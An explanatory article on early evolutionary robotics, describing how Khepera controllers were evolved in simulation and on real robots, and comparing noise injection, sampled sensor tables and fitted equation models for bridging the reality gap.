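# Noise injection and sampled sensor models in early evolutionary robotics

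## Evolving Khepera controllers in simulation, and the reality gap

Evolutionary robotics is a way of developing a robot's control program by artificial selection instead of writing it by hand. A computer generates a batch of random candidate programs, and each one drives the robot for a short time and gets a score. The better scorers become parents of the next batch, and this repeats until a candidate can do the task. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (1998) report in *Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey of work on real robots, that most projects first searched in simulation and then tested the best candidates on the physical robot.

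In the early and middle 1990s, several European groups evolved controllers in simulation for the same small robot, Khepera, and met the same difficulty. A simple simulated sensor gives an identical reading every time the simulated robot stands in the same place, but a real sensor does not. To address this, the groups added different kinds and amounts of noise, meaning random error, to the simulated sensors and motors. Their experiments were small (a handful of runs, one type of robot, simple tasks), and the running times below reflect the slow computers of the period.

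### The genetic algorithm

Selection acts on the controller, the program that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. In most of these experiments, the controller is a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by links with numerical strengths called weights. If the network's layout is fixed, a list of its weights describes the controller completely. A genetic algorithm searches over such lists.

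Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used a very simple evolutionary algorithm. The computer started with 80 lists of random numbers between −0.5 and +0.5. It turned each list into a neural network, which drove the robot while the computer scored its performance. This score was the controller's fitness. After testing all 80 controllers one at a time, the computer bred a new population of 80.

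*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996), a later account of the same experiment, describes the breeding steps. The computer rescaled the scores and assigned offspring at random in proportion to them, so a good controller tended to leave several copies and a poor one few or none. It paired the copies at random and, in about one pair out of ten, cut both lists of numbers at the same point and swapped the tails (crossover). It then changed each number with probability 0.2 by adding a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5 (mutation). Each list had 20 numbers, so mutation changed four on average.

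This loop selects controllers by score, regardless of why they scored well. That makes the method attractive, because nobody has to work out in advance how the robot should steer, but it also causes most of the trouble with simulators.

A trial is one run of a controller from one starting position, and an evaluation is the set of trials whose scores determine the controller's fitness. Floreano and Mondada gave each controller a single trial, which saves time but is unreliable. They note that in the early generations, a robot's chance of avoiding a crash depended a good deal on where it started. A group at the University of Sussex ran several trials per controller. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) used a simulated robot with touch sensors to compare two ways of combining the scores. Using the average score as the fitness produced controllers with better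 average performance but a very poor worst case. The worst and average performances were much closer together when only the worst score counted.

### Khepera and the fitness function

Khepera, a robot from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, is a disc 55 mm across, 30 mm high and 70 g in weight. It rests on two wheels and two small Teflon balls. Each wheel has its own motor and can turn in either direction at up to 80 mm per second. Eight infrared sensors sit around the edge, six at the front and two at the back. Floreano explains in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics* that the sensors work in two modes. In active mode, a sensor emits infrared light and measures how much comes back, so a nearby wall gives a high reading. In passive mode, it measures only the infrared already present, which roughly indicates how bright the surroundings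 are.

In the Lausanne experiments, the sensors in active mode responded only to objects within 4 or 5 cm. Their readings are hard to predict from a formula because they do not change in proportion to distance, and they vary with the object's surface and the room's lighting.

Floreano and Mondada's network had eight inputs, one per sensor, and two outputs, one per wheel. At each step the output for wheel j is

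o_j(t) = σ( Σ w_ij s_i(t) + Σ r_kj o_k(t−1) + θ_j ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here s_i is the reading of sensor i, scaled to the range 0 to 1, w_ij is the weight from that sensor to the wheel, and θ_j is a constant that shifts the unit's threshold. The middle term feeds back output from the previous step through the recurrent weights r_kj, which gives the network a little memory. An output of 0.5 stops the wheel, while 1 and 0 drive it at full speed in opposite directions.

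The task was to keep moving without hitting anything. At every step the computer worked out

F = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − I)

and averaged it over the controller's life. V is the average speed at which the two wheels turn, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between the wheels' signed speeds, taken as a positive number. I is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active. All three run from 0 to 1.

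V rewards speed, and without it a robot standing still far from any wall would get the maximum score. The factor 1 − √Δv rewards driving straight. Floreano points out that without it, a robot could get the maximum score by spinning on the spot with its wheels turning in opposite directions. The last factor rewards keeping away from objects, and without it selection would favour robots that drive straight into a wall at top speed. Because the factors are multiplied, the score is zero if any one of them is zero. Because of the square root, a wheel difference of only 0.01 lowers the score by a tenth, and a difference of 0.25 halves it.

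The formula uses only quantities from the robot's own wheels and sensors, so it can score the same controller in simulation and on a real Khepera. Counting the grid squares a robot visits would work in a simulator, but a real Khepera cannot determine its position without extra equipment.

### Evolution on the physical robot

Floreano and Mondada evolved their controllers without a simulator. They put one Khepera in a closed loop of corridor, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside and 8 to 12 cm wide, with polystyrene walls and a 60-watt bulb overhead. A light cable with rotating contacts connected it to a workstation, which ran the networks and the genetic algorithm. The robot tested the 80 controllers one after another. Between controllers, the computer drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that one controller would not start exactly where the last had got stuck.

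By about the 50th generation, the best controllers drove smooth laps without touching the walls. Floreano and Mondada tested some of the best late controllers with new objects, in sunlight and on other Kheperas, and these also worked. The published fitness curves average only three runs, but Floreano and Mondada report that the result held in many repetitions.

The Khepera is round and can drive either way, yet in every run the controllers came to drive with the six-sensor side in front, because those that went backwards got stuck in corners they could not detect. The best robots peaked at 48 mm per second in open space, well short of the 80 available, and continuing to 200 generations did not change that. The network updated the wheels only once every 300 ms. At full speed the robot covers 24 mm in that time, around half the reach of its sensors, which is too far to travel between updates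 in a narrow corridor. Selection had fitted the controllers to one body with one sensor layout and one update rate, and it can fit them just as closely to the peculiarities of a simulator.

Evolution on the real robot was slow. Each controller ran for 80 actions of 300 ms, or 24 seconds, so a generation of 80 controllers took 32 minutes. The five-second random drives added nearly 7 minutes, which accounts for the 39 minutes per generation that Floreano and Mondada report. At that rate, 100 generations take 65 hours, and three such runs take about eight days. A faster computer would not shorten this, because the robot has to carry out the movements in real time.

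Harder tasks took even longer. In the main experiment in Floreano and Mondada's 1996 paper, Khepera had to return to a charging spot before its battery ran out, and the run lasted ten days. It was that short only because the battery was simulated and drained in about 20 seconds. They estimated that the same run would have taken about six years with the real battery. A follow-up with obstacles in the arena ran for almost 1,000 hours and succeeded only in part.

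Simulation removes this limit, at least while the simulated world stays simple. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995), each 1,000-evaluation search for an obstacle-avoidance controller took about 40 minutes on a workstation. Each evaluation was two trials of 20 simulated seconds, so the same search on a physical Khepera would have taken about 11 hours of driving.

### The reality gap

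Transfer means running a controller evolved in simulation on the real robot. The reality gap is the difference between how the controller behaves in simulation and on the robot. Some gap is unavoidable because every simulator leaves things out.

Floreano and Mondada gave the reality gap as one of their reasons for avoiding simulation. They wrote that nobody could guarantee a smooth transfer, and that even after an apparently good one it was hard to establish that the robot was doing what it had done in the simulator, because this meant comparing exact numbers with behaviour in a noisy world. They added that a realistic simulator might occupy specialised programmers for many months and cost more than a robot.

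The reality gap is a bigger problem for evolved controllers than for hand-written ones. A programmer who steers a robot away from walls has a reason for each rule, and that reason usually holds in the real world too. A genetic algorithm selects controllers only by their score. A run like the Lausanne one tests 8,000 controllers, and any that score higher because of an error in the simulator will leave more offspring. For example, if the simulated sensors always return exactly the same number at a given distance from a wall, a controller could time its turns with a precision no real sensor allows, and it would score well. A behaviour that scores well only because of a feature of the simulator that the real world lacks is a simulator exploit.

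Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known warning about simulation before any of the Khepera experiments. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a paper for a December 1991 conference in Paris, published in 1992, he proposed evolving robot programs and expected to have to do much of the work in simulation. In a passage that Jakobi and colleagues quote, he saw "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensing and movement differ from their simulated versions and the dynamics of the world are very hard to reproduce. He added that sensors give at best a "fuzzy approximation" to what they seem to measure and often return something else altogether.

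How far this applied to Khepera was debatable. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that Brooks had quite different robots in mind and thought Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than most. It is small and round, it moves on a flat floor, and its proximity sensors respond only to very close objects.

The Sussex group responded to the danger with a set of recommendations. Harvey and colleagues included most of them in a July 1992 report, and Cliff, Harvey and Husbands repeated them in a 1993 journal article, *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*.

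They wanted simulators to be based on measured data. The builder should record how the real sensors and motors respond, regularly test the evolved controllers on the robot, and correct the simulator wherever it disagreed badly with the robot. Where this was not accurate enough, the builder could feed simulated signals into the real sensor or motor and record the response. They judged accuracy from the robot's point of view: "it is not our world that is being simulated, but the robot's". A simulator for Khepera can ignore the colour of the walls as a person sees it, but must accurately reproduce the readings an infrared sensor gets from them. The most literal way to follow this advice is to record the sensor readings in a table for the simulator to look up.

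They also wanted noise at all levels, and put this "above all" the rest. The 1992 simulator had random error in the robot's calculated movement and in every unit of its neural network. Jakobi and colleagues restated the advice in 1995 and added that the noise should be "appropriately profiled", so that its size and distribution match the real robot's.

The Sussex group also expected the choice of controller to help, because a network of noise-tolerant units could treat a small discrepancy between the simulator and the robot as a bit more noise. This is plausible for errors that vary from moment to moment, but less so for errors that always go the same way. If the simulated sensors always read a tenth too high, a network that has learned to ignore random flicker will not correct for this, and the robot will turn too late at every wall.

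A further recommendation was to add more noise than had been measured, an idea Jakobi and colleagues trace to Sussex papers of 1992 and 1993. The extra noise would blur the simulator's errors, and a controller that could cope with this "envelope-of-noise" ought to transfer to the real robot better than one used only to the uncertainty already in the model. This conflicts somewhat with the advice on profiling, which was to match the simulated noise to the robot's, and nobody had said how much extra noise to add.

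When the group first published its advice, it had no transfer results to support it. Harvey and colleagues had evolved controllers for a simulation of a robot built at Sussex, and the next phase of the project was to check that simulation against the robot itself. They did not expect to rely on simulation indefinitely, because simulating even a moderately detailed camera was painfully slow on the computers of 1992, and they were already working on a way to evolve vision-guided robots in the real world. Khepera was simple enough to allow a direct test of the advice. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers for it in simulation with no noise, with the measured amount of noise and with double that amount, and then ran them on the real robot.

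## Simulators built from tables of recorded sensor readings

At Italy's National Research Council in Rome, Stefano Nolfi, Orazio Miglino and Domenico Parisi built a Khepera simulator around tables of recorded sensor readings. The simulator stored readings that a real Khepera had produced in front of real objects and returned them whenever the simulated robot stood in a matching position, rather than calculating them from a theory of infrared light. Such a look-up table is called a sampled sensor model. *How to Evolve Autonomous Robots*, a 1994 paper by Nolfi, Floreano, Miglino and Mondada, describes the method and the first experiment with it.

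### Recording the tables

The experimenters placed the robot in front of a wall and had it turn on the spot while the computer recorded all eight infrared sensors at 180 orientations, 2° apart. They repeated this at 20 distances from the wall, which gave 3,600 positions and 28,800 readings for one type of object. If the distances were spread evenly over the 4 or 5 cm that the sensors can reach, they were 2 to 2.5 mm apart.

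Distance and orientation are enough because a long wall looks the same all along its length and a cylinder looks the same from every side. Each type of object needs its own table, so adding a cylinder to the simulated world requires another 20 turns of the robot and another 28,800 readings.

Floreano printed example rows from a table of sensor readings in a 2005 conference tutorial. At 1 mm from an object and 0°, the sample value is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning the robot by 2° lowers it to 0.96, and backing off to 2 mm lowers it to 0.95.

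The simulator also used a table for the robot's movement. It allowed 20 settings for each motor, which makes 400 combinations. The experimenters measured how far the real robot moved and turned for some of these and filled in the rest by symmetry. For example, if setting the left wheel to 5 and the right wheel to 12 turns the robot 4° to the left, swapping the settings should turn it 4° to the right. Left–right symmetry alone reduces the number of measurements from 400 to 210, made up of the 20 combinations with equal settings and one from each of the 190 mirrored pairs.

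Completing the table by left–right symmetry assumes that the two motors are identical, but researchers record sensor readings largely because supposedly identical parts differ. A Khepera with one slightly weak motor drifts to one side, and a table completed this way can miss part of that drift.

### One simulated step

The numbers in this example are invented, but the sequence is the one a table-based simulator goes through.

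Suppose the robot's edge is 21.3 mm from a wall and the robot is turned 30.9° to the left of facing the wall squarely, so the wall is ahead and to the right. If the table has an entry for every 2 mm and every 2°, the simulator picks the nearest one, 22 mm and 30°, which holds eight readings. It divides each reading by 1,024, because Khepera's sensors report whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. It then adds a random error between −0.05 and +0.05 to each result and raises any negative value to 0.

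| Sensor | Reading in the table | Scaled | Random error | Input to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (far left) | 0 | 0.000 | +0.012 | 0.012 |
| 2 (left) | 20 | 0.020 | −0.031 | 0.000 |
| 3 (front left) | 130 | 0.127 | +0.008 | 0.135 |
| 4 (front right) | 360 | 0.352 | −0.034 | 0.318 |
| 5 (right) | 410 | 0.400 | +0.021 | 0.421 |
| 6 (far right) | 90 | 0.088 | +0.040 | 0.128 |
| 7 (back) | 0 | 0.000 | −0.017 | 0.000 |
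| 8 (back) | 0 | 0.000 | +0.003 | 0.003 |

The network turns these inputs into two wheel commands. For simplicity, suppose both output units have a constant of 1.6 and the only nonzero weights are those to the left wheel, −1.5 from sensor 4 and −2 from sensor 5. The left unit's sum is then 1.6 − 1.5 × 0.318 − 2 × 0.421 = 0.281, and the σ function turns this into an output of 0.57. The right unit's sum is just its constant, which gives an output of 0.83. With 20 motor settings numbered from 0 to 19, these outputs fall in settings 11 and 16.

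The simulator now looks up the pair (11, 16) in the motor table. If the entry is 3.2 mm forward and 4.3° to the left, the simulator moves the robot by that amount, leaving it 18.6 mm from the wall and pointing 35.2° to the left of square. The next step starts from the table entry for 18 mm and 36°.

The random error has little effect in this step, because without it the left output would have been 0.568, which falls in the same motor setting. It matters over a whole trial, in which the robot may return to this table entry many times. When a sensor has nothing in range and should read 0, the error can only raise the reading, because the simulator removes negative values.

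### What a table captures

The simplest formula for a proximity sensor gives a reading that falls with distance and angle, and a simulator built on it applies the same formula to all eight of the Khepera robot's sensors. Real sensors differ even when they are the same model from the same factory. Floreano's tutorial shows this with plots of readings from the Khepera's fourth and eighth sensors, and attributes such differences to slight variations in electronics or mechanics.

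These differences matter for an evolved controller because they do not average out. Suppose the front-left sensor reads a fifth lower than the front-right one at the same distance from a wall, and a controller steers down a corridor by keeping the two readings equal. It drives down the middle in a simulator with ideal sensors, but on the robot it drifts towards the left wall until the readings match. In a simulator built from a table of the robot's recorded readings, the imbalance is present from the first generation, so selection favours weights that compensate for it.

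A table also includes effects that nobody has identified. The recorded numbers depend on the exact angle of each sensor in the body, how its reading falls off with distance, the paper on the wall and the lamp in the room. A programmer who writes an equation has to think of each of these or leave it out.

### The first experiment, and 30 more generations on the robot

Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved a population of 100 controllers for 300 generations. Each controller was tested in two trials of 500 steps, so a run required 30 million steps. This took about an hour in simulation, at more than 8,000 steps per second. On a physical Khepera, the same run would have taken over 800 hours, or nearly five weeks without a break, at about a tenth of a second per step.

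Although the simulator added noise to the sensor readings, the controllers performed worse on the real robot than in simulation. The experimenters then continued evolution on the robot, starting from the population that had evolved in simulation. Performance returned to its earlier level within 30 more generations.

Nolfi and his co-authors took this as support for running the long early search, when most controllers are useless, in simulation and making a short final adjustment on the robot. Miglino, Lund and Nolfi repeated this advice in 1995 for any controller that performs worse on the robot than in simulation.

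The recovery is evidence that the simulated generations had produced behaviour useful outside the simulator, but it is only weak evidence that the table was good, because 30 generations is a long adjustment. Floreano and Mondada started from random numbers on a real Khepera, and their controllers drove smooth laps by about the 50th generation. The two projects used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves open how much of the final performance came from the simulator. Settling that would require running a second population on the robot from random weights for the same 30 generations. A third population, transferred to the robot from a much cruder simulator, would show whether the careful sampling had helped, since further evolution on the robot might have corrected those controllers too.

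The final phase of up to 30 generations could also take a lot of robot time. If the robot ran the same 100 controllers for the same two trials, each generation took 2 hours 47 minutes, and 30 generations took 83 hours. Floreano and Mondada's entire run of 100 generations took 65 hours. The total is still far less than 800 hours, but nearly all of it is robot time, and a second robot with different sensors might need its own final phase.

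The experiment also does not show what caused the drop. The noise may have been of the wrong kind or size, the motor table may have been too symmetrical, or the readings near corners may have been wrong. The Sussex group thought the sampling had been too coarse. Some of the drop may also have been luck. With only two trials per controller, the highest scorer in a population of 100 has usually had favourable starting positions as well as good weights, so it tends to score lower when retested, even in the same simulator.

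### Corners

A sampled table contains the sensor readings for a robot in front of one object. Near a corner, two walls are in range at once and no entry matches, so the simulator needs a rule for combining two sets of readings.

FARSA, the Rome group's later open-source simulator for evolving robot controllers, implements one such rule for sampled infrared sensors in *kheperasensors.cpp*, a source file by Massera, Nolfi and colleagues with copyright dates from 2007 to 2012. For each object in the arena, the program works out the distance and angle from the robot and fetches eight readings from the table for that type of object. It adds these to a running total for each sensor, capped at 1. After the last object, it applies noise once to the combined value.

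For example, if one wall gives a sensor a reading of 300 and a second wall gives it 250, the simulator uses 550. If each wall gives 600, the sum exceeds the sensor's scale, so the simulator uses the maximum reading.

Adding the separate readings for two walls will generally not give the reading for both together, because a Khepera sensor's reading does not rise in proportion to the light it receives. Adding is still a reasonable guess, since a sensor facing two surfaces receives light from both. The loop does not account for one object partly hiding another.

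Errors in simulated corner readings can matter a good deal. In Lausanne, corners determined which end of the robots ended up facing forward as they drove. A controller evolved on summed readings may learn to escape from corners that produce different readings on the real robot.

Corners could also be recorded, but a right-angled corner requires two distances, one to each wall, as well as the orientation. With 20 values for each distance and 180 orientations, there would be 20 × 20 × 180 = 72,000 positions and 576,000 readings. At an assumed speed of one position per second, recording them would take 20 hours, compared with one hour for a plain wall.

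The FARSA code has proximity tables for walls, small cylinders and large cylinders. It also avoids extra recording by using the large-cylinder table for other robots. The sampled sensors cannot detect any other type of object.

### How the tables grow

As with corners, each new variable multiplies the size of the table by the number of values it can take. Five shades of wall turn 28,800 readings into 144,000, and adding five levels of room lighting makes 720,000. An irregular object looks different from each side, so its table needs a third variable for the side the robot is facing. With 36 viewing directions, the table would hold more than a million readings. Two objects, each with its own distance and angle, need 3,600 × 3,600 combinations, or about 13 million, which would take 150 days to record at one per second.

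Lighting is easy to overlook because the experimenter does not place it in the arena. K-Team, the company that makes the Khepera, tested the infrared sensors of a later model, the Khepera II, and warned that ambient light strongly affects them. According to its note, the sensors' ability to detect objects is completely different in full daylight than in total darkness, and K-Team ran all its tests under a constant 35-watt white lamp. A table recorded under a laboratory lamp in the evening may therefore be wrong for the same robot beside a window the next morning.

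Floreano's tutorial states that sampling "guarantees an excellent transfer" with 5% noise added to the stored values, citing the 1995 paper by Miglino, Lund and Nolfi. It adds that the method is feasible only for simple sensors and for simple environments with square and circular objects. "Guarantees" is too strong, because in the 1994 result controllers evolved on a sampled table with noise still got worse on the robot. The limit to simple sensors and environments is easier to defend, because it follows from the arithmetic.

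Cameras are clearly beyond that limit, because what a camera records depends on everything in view, which no short list of distances and angles can describe. Meyer and colleagues cite the example of a football-playing Khepera built by Smith in 1997, with a one-dimensional camera that fed 16 visual inputs to the network. Smith evolved it with a different kind of simulation, which models only the few features the behaviour depends on.

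### One robot's table, or several

A table captures the quirks of one robot's sensors, which helps controllers evolved with it to work on that robot but may hurt them on others. If selection has tuned the weights to compensate for a weak front-left sensor, the same weights will be wrong on a robot whose front-left sensor is strong. How serious this is depends on the task. Floreano and Mondada evolved controllers on one physical Khepera, which fits them to its sensors at least as closely as a table does, and some of the best still worked on other Kheperas.

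Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen (2012), in *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, used tables in a way that removes the risk. They sampled four proximity sensors on each of two e-pucks, round two-wheeled teaching robots 75 mm across, which gave eight sets of readings. At the start of every simulated trial, the simulator assigned one of the eight sets at random to each sensor. A controller that relied on the peculiarities of one sensor would usually get a different set of readings in the next trial, so such reliance gave no advantage. They also measured how much the readings varied at each distance during sampling and added noise to match.

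The robot had to navigate a 2 m by 2 m maze with three T-junctions. Lights flashed as it entered, and it had to remember them to make the correct two turns. In one set of 30 runs, the neural network drove the wheels directly. Duarte and colleagues then tested the five best controllers on a real e-puck, 16 times each. These controllers solved the maze in 79% of simulated trials and 81% of real ones.

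Individual results varied widely around that average. Two controllers scored 88% and 86% in simulation and 100% on the robot, while another fell from 79% to 56%. With 16 tests each, chance can move a score by ten points or more in either direction. In the second set of runs, the network only chose between three hand-written behaviours (follow the wall, turn left and turn right), and the corresponding figures were 98% and 95%.

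The results show that controllers evolved on sampled sensors can keep their average performance on a real robot in a task much harder than avoiding walls. Duarte and colleagues did not compare the random assignment with a single fixed table, so they could not tell whether it was responsible.

### Nolfi's cylinder robots, and Khepera as its own surveyor

Nolfi kept within the method's limits in his own later work. Between 1995 and 1997 he evolved controllers for a Khepera with a gripper that had to remove small cylinders from an arena by picking them up and dropping them outside the walls. The arena suited a table-based simulator because it contained only two kinds of object, walls and identical cylinders.

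Most of the difficulties were in the selection. Meyer and colleagues report that the score counted the cylinders released outside the arena, with a small bonus for picking one up. Making the robot meet extra cylinders while it was carrying one also helped, because otherwise selection had too few chances to favour controllers that ignored the extra ones. The best results came from networks with several modules, in which evolution determined which module controlled the robot at each moment.

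In a simpler experiment, published in 1996, the Khepera robot had to explore, avoid the walls and stay close to a cylinder once it found one. From most positions, the infrared readings for a wall and for a cylinder are hard to tell apart. The evolved controllers solved this by moving, both in simulation and on the real robot. *Exemplificative experiments*, a demonstration page for the FARSA software, includes a version of this task and describes how the robot's reactions to its changing readings settle into a steady back-and-forth movement that keeps it near the cylinder.

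This success is a stronger test of the tables than obstacle avoidance. To avoid a wall, a robot needs little more than readings that rise as it gets closer. To settle beside a cylinder but not beside a wall, it needs simulated readings that differ between the two objects in the same way as the real ones, over a whole sequence of small movements. A formula that treated every surface alike would have removed the difference the controller relied on.

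Recording tables by hand was tedious, so Lund and Miglino (1996), in *From simulated to real robots*, presented a semi-autonomous procedure in which the Khepera robot helps to build its own simulator. Most of the work consists of turning by small amounts and reading sensors, which the robot can do itself.

Lund and Miglino evolved neural controllers in the resulting simulator and moved them to the real robot. According to Meyer and colleagues, the network had no units between its inputs and outputs, and the score had the same three parts as Floreano and Mondada's. Lund and Miglino reported that this kind of simulator avoided the expected loss of performance. That is a better result than the one from 1994, but in this task the robot spends much of its time out of range of everything, where the table's entries are all close to zero and can hardly be wrong.

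### Tables in 2026

Evolutionary robotics still uses tables of recorded readings, though most are now much smaller. Webots, a widely used robot simulator, describes a distance sensor with a short table in which each row gives a distance, the value the sensor returns there and an amount of noise. In a five-row example from teaching slides by EPFL (2022), the Lausanne institute where Khepera originated, the sensor returns 1,000 at any distance up to 10 cm, 400 at 20 cm, 50 at 30 cm and 30 at 37 cm. The three middle rows have a noise value of 0.1.

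The list replaces 28,800 numbers with 15. It has no column for angle, which the simulator has to work out from the geometry, and nothing in it ties the curve to a particular sensor on a particular robot. Unlike the bare 1994 grid, it includes a noise figure for each distance. According to the slides, the calibration is often approximate.

In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) used tables of this kind to evolve pairs of simulated e-pucks that had to find a feeding place and could signal to each other. He rebuilt the robot in PyBullet, a general physics simulator, and copied the positions, response tables and noise levels of its infrared sensors from Webots. The readings fall from 4,095 to 67 over a range of 7 cm.

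Montes-Gonzalez checked the rebuilt robot's movement against Webots. It drove at 0.1255 m per second, compared with 0.1256 in Webots, and turned on the spot at 4.62 radians per second, compared with 4.83. He attributes the difference in turning speed to slipping wheels. Because the check compares one simulator with another, it can't detect errors carried over from the Webots tables. The 1994 experimenters, by contrast, took their readings directly from the robot.

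Other recent simulators use no recorded readings. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) simulates a robot resembling an e-puck, with eight proximity sensors modelled as straight lines drawn outwards from the robot's centre. Each sensor returns 1 if an obstacle touches the robot and 0 if there is none within 20 cm. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi and colleagues (2026) used Gazebo, another general simulator, and added bell-curve (Gaussian) noise to its infrared and laser distance readings. Their simulated ground sensors, which tell the robot which part of the arena it is in, are correct with a probability of 85%.

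Teaching has moved in the same direction. The laboratory that produced Floreano's tutorial runs an evolutionary-robotics course at EPFL whose practical exercises use MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes forces and contacts between moving bodies. Such engines can simulate walking and grasping robots, for which the hard part is contact with the ground or an object. A table indexed by distance and angle does not describe that contact.

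## Simulators built from equations fitted to sensor readings

At the University of Sussex, Jakobi and colleagues simulated the same robot, Khepera, using equations instead of stored readings. They wrote equations for how its sensors and wheels should respond, then set the constants using recordings from the real robot. An equation whose constants are set this way is a fitted sensor model. Meyer and colleagues call the Sussex simulator Khepsim.

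Jakobi and colleagues chose by intuition which factors to include in the equations. They included the distance from a sensor to the nearest object, for example, but not the object's height. They then put the robot in known situations, recorded the sensor readings and how much they varied, and found the equations' constants by curve fitting.

As an invented example, suppose the equation for a reading is a/d² + b, where d is the distance to a wall, and the real sensor returns 787 at 2 cm and 49 at 5 cm. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives a × (0.25 − 0.04) = 738, so a is about 3,514 and b is about −92. Two readings are enough to determine both constants, but an error in either reading makes the constants wrong. With hundreds of readings, no pair of constants fits them all exactly, so the fitting program picks the pair with the smallest total error. Random errors in single readings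 then largely cancel out.

### The infrared formula

The formula for the infrared sensors adds up ten terms of this kind:

I = Σ cos θ_i (a/d_i² + b), for i = 1 to 10, with a = 3515 and b = −91.4.

The simulator draws ten rays from each sensor, fanned out over 180°. d_i is the distance along ray i to the first thing it hits, and θ_i is the angle between that ray and the direction the sensor faces. The cosine is 1 straight ahead and 0 at the sides, so an object in front adds more to the reading than one beside the sensor. The term a/d² makes the reading fall steeply with distance. The negative constant b lowers every ray's contribution by the same amount, so distant objects do not register.

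A ray pointing straight ahead contributes nothing when a/d² equals 91.4, at d = √(3515/91.4), or about 6.2. Jakobi and colleagues give no unit, but centimetres fit the robot. In millimetres, the sensor could not detect anything more than 6 mm away, whereas Floreano and Mondada's sensors responded at 4 or 5 cm. Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) puts the maximum range at about 8 cm, although its simulator typically cuts a head-on reading to zero when the wall is about 6 cm from the robot's edge.

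The table below gives the formula's values for a sensor squarely facing a long, flat wall. The calculation assumes that the rays are 20° apart and that negative contributions count as zero, because the published description leaves both points unclear.

| Distance to wall (cm) | One ray straight ahead | All ten rays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 787 | 2,839 |
| 3 | 299 | 1,005 |
| 4 | 128 | 367 |
| 5 | 49 | 113 |
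| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | −20, counted as 0 | 0 |

A Khepera sensor's reading cannot exceed 1,023, so the simulated sensor is already at its maximum at 2 cm. Almost all the useful variation in its readings lies between 3 and 6 cm. At top speed, the robot crosses that range in less than 0.4 seconds, or about four simulator updates.

The same ten rays also model curved objects. For a cylinder with a radius of 4 cm, like the four in the Sussex obstacle course, the two rays nearest the centre travel almost the same distance as they would to a wall, the next two travel further, and the rest miss. At 3 cm the formula gives 748 for the cylinder and 1,005 for the wall. This difference comes from the geometry, so no sensor readings from a cylinder were needed.

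### The lamp and the wheels

For the light-seeking task, Jakobi and colleagues put a 60-watt desk lamp at one end of a 110 by 70 cm arena. In the simulator they replaced the lamp with five points of light. The direct light reaching a sensor is

D = (−4.15 + Σ L_i k_i)/d²,

where d is the average distance to the five points, and L_i is 1 if nothing blocks the line to point i and 0 if something does. The weight k_i is 8.24 for the centre point, 4.24 for the points on either side of it and 4.19 for the two at the edges, because a real lamp is brightest in the middle. With all five points in view, the top of the fraction is 20.95. If an obstacle hides everything but one edge, it drops to 0.04, so a sensor that only glimpses the rim of the lamp is practically in the dark.

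The simulator adds light reflected from the walls. It sends ten rays out from the sensor and, from each point where one lands, checks the lines to all five points of the lamp. In total, a light reading takes 65 rays, compared with 10 for an infrared reading. A final fitted equation, V = 55 + 1/√A, converts the total light, A, to the sensor's output, which falls as the light gets brighter, as it does on the real robot. If there are no reflections and the whole lamp is in view, 1/√A is proportional to the distance from the lamp, so the reading increases linearly as the robot backs away.

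The wheel model copies the feedback routine that the Khepera robot uses to hold a wheel at its target speed. Every 100 ms the simulator calculates P, the gap between target and actual speed divided by 0.1; I, the sum of P over the last five steps; and D, which depends on how much the speed changed in the previous step. The correction is 3800 P + 800 I + 100 D. Jakobi and colleagues found that the model best matched the real robot's movement with the same three constants that the robot's own routine uses, which is a good sign that the equation has the right form.

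Suppose a wheel is turning 10 mm per second too slowly after a period with no error. P and I are both 100, and the correction is 460,000. Jakobi and colleagues use a constant of 50,000 to represent the robot's mass, and dividing by it gives 9.2 mm per second, so the wheel makes up most of the shortfall in one step. Their printed equation leaves out this division, but the speeds make no sense without it. The simulator also models friction as a noisy threshold that a wheel must overcome to start moving, and treats each wheel's path during a step as an arc of a circle.

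### Tables or equations

Jakobi and colleagues presented their method as an improvement on the Rome group's tables. They objected to the coarse grid and suspected that the 1994 experiment had taken too few readings at each point to establish the sensors' statistical properties. The second concern is a good one, because if an experimenter records a position once and the sensor happens to read high, the simulated sensor reads high there in every trial. A single reading also doesn't show how much the sensor varies, so the experimenter has to choose the size of the noise some other way. Taking ten readings at each position would solve both problems but require ten times as much recording.

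Fitting two constants to a large set of readings avoids this only if the equation has the right shape, an assumption that a table does not make. Where the real sensor departs from the formula, the simulator will be wrong in the same direction every time, and more data will not help.

Their other argument was that equations carry over to new environments. This holds if the surfaces are like those used in the fitting. An experimenter can add a wall, narrow a corridor or rotate a corner without taking new sensor readings, and because each ray stops at the first object it hits, objects correctly hide what is behind them. But the formula has a single value of *a*, and a surface that reflects more or less infrared needs its own. The Sussex arena had yellow-painted wooden walls and grey cardboard cylinders, and the published model has no term to distinguish them.

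This generality required more computing time. Each 40-minute obstacle-avoidance run simulated 400,000 steps, or roughly 170 per second, while the Rome simulator ran more than 8,000 per second. The two groups used different networks and possibly different computers, so the ratio of nearly fifty to one is only a rough guide, but looking up a number plainly takes less computation than tracing 80 rays.

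Jakobi and colleagues acknowledged that the Sussex model also had gaps. It gave all eight sensors the same constants and so ignored the differences between individual sensors that a table records automatically. Fitting each sensor separately would have fixed this, but it would have required 16 infrared constants instead of two. The model also used one simple, roughly bell-shaped distribution of noise at the measured level, although the group had advised matching the noise profile of each sensor.

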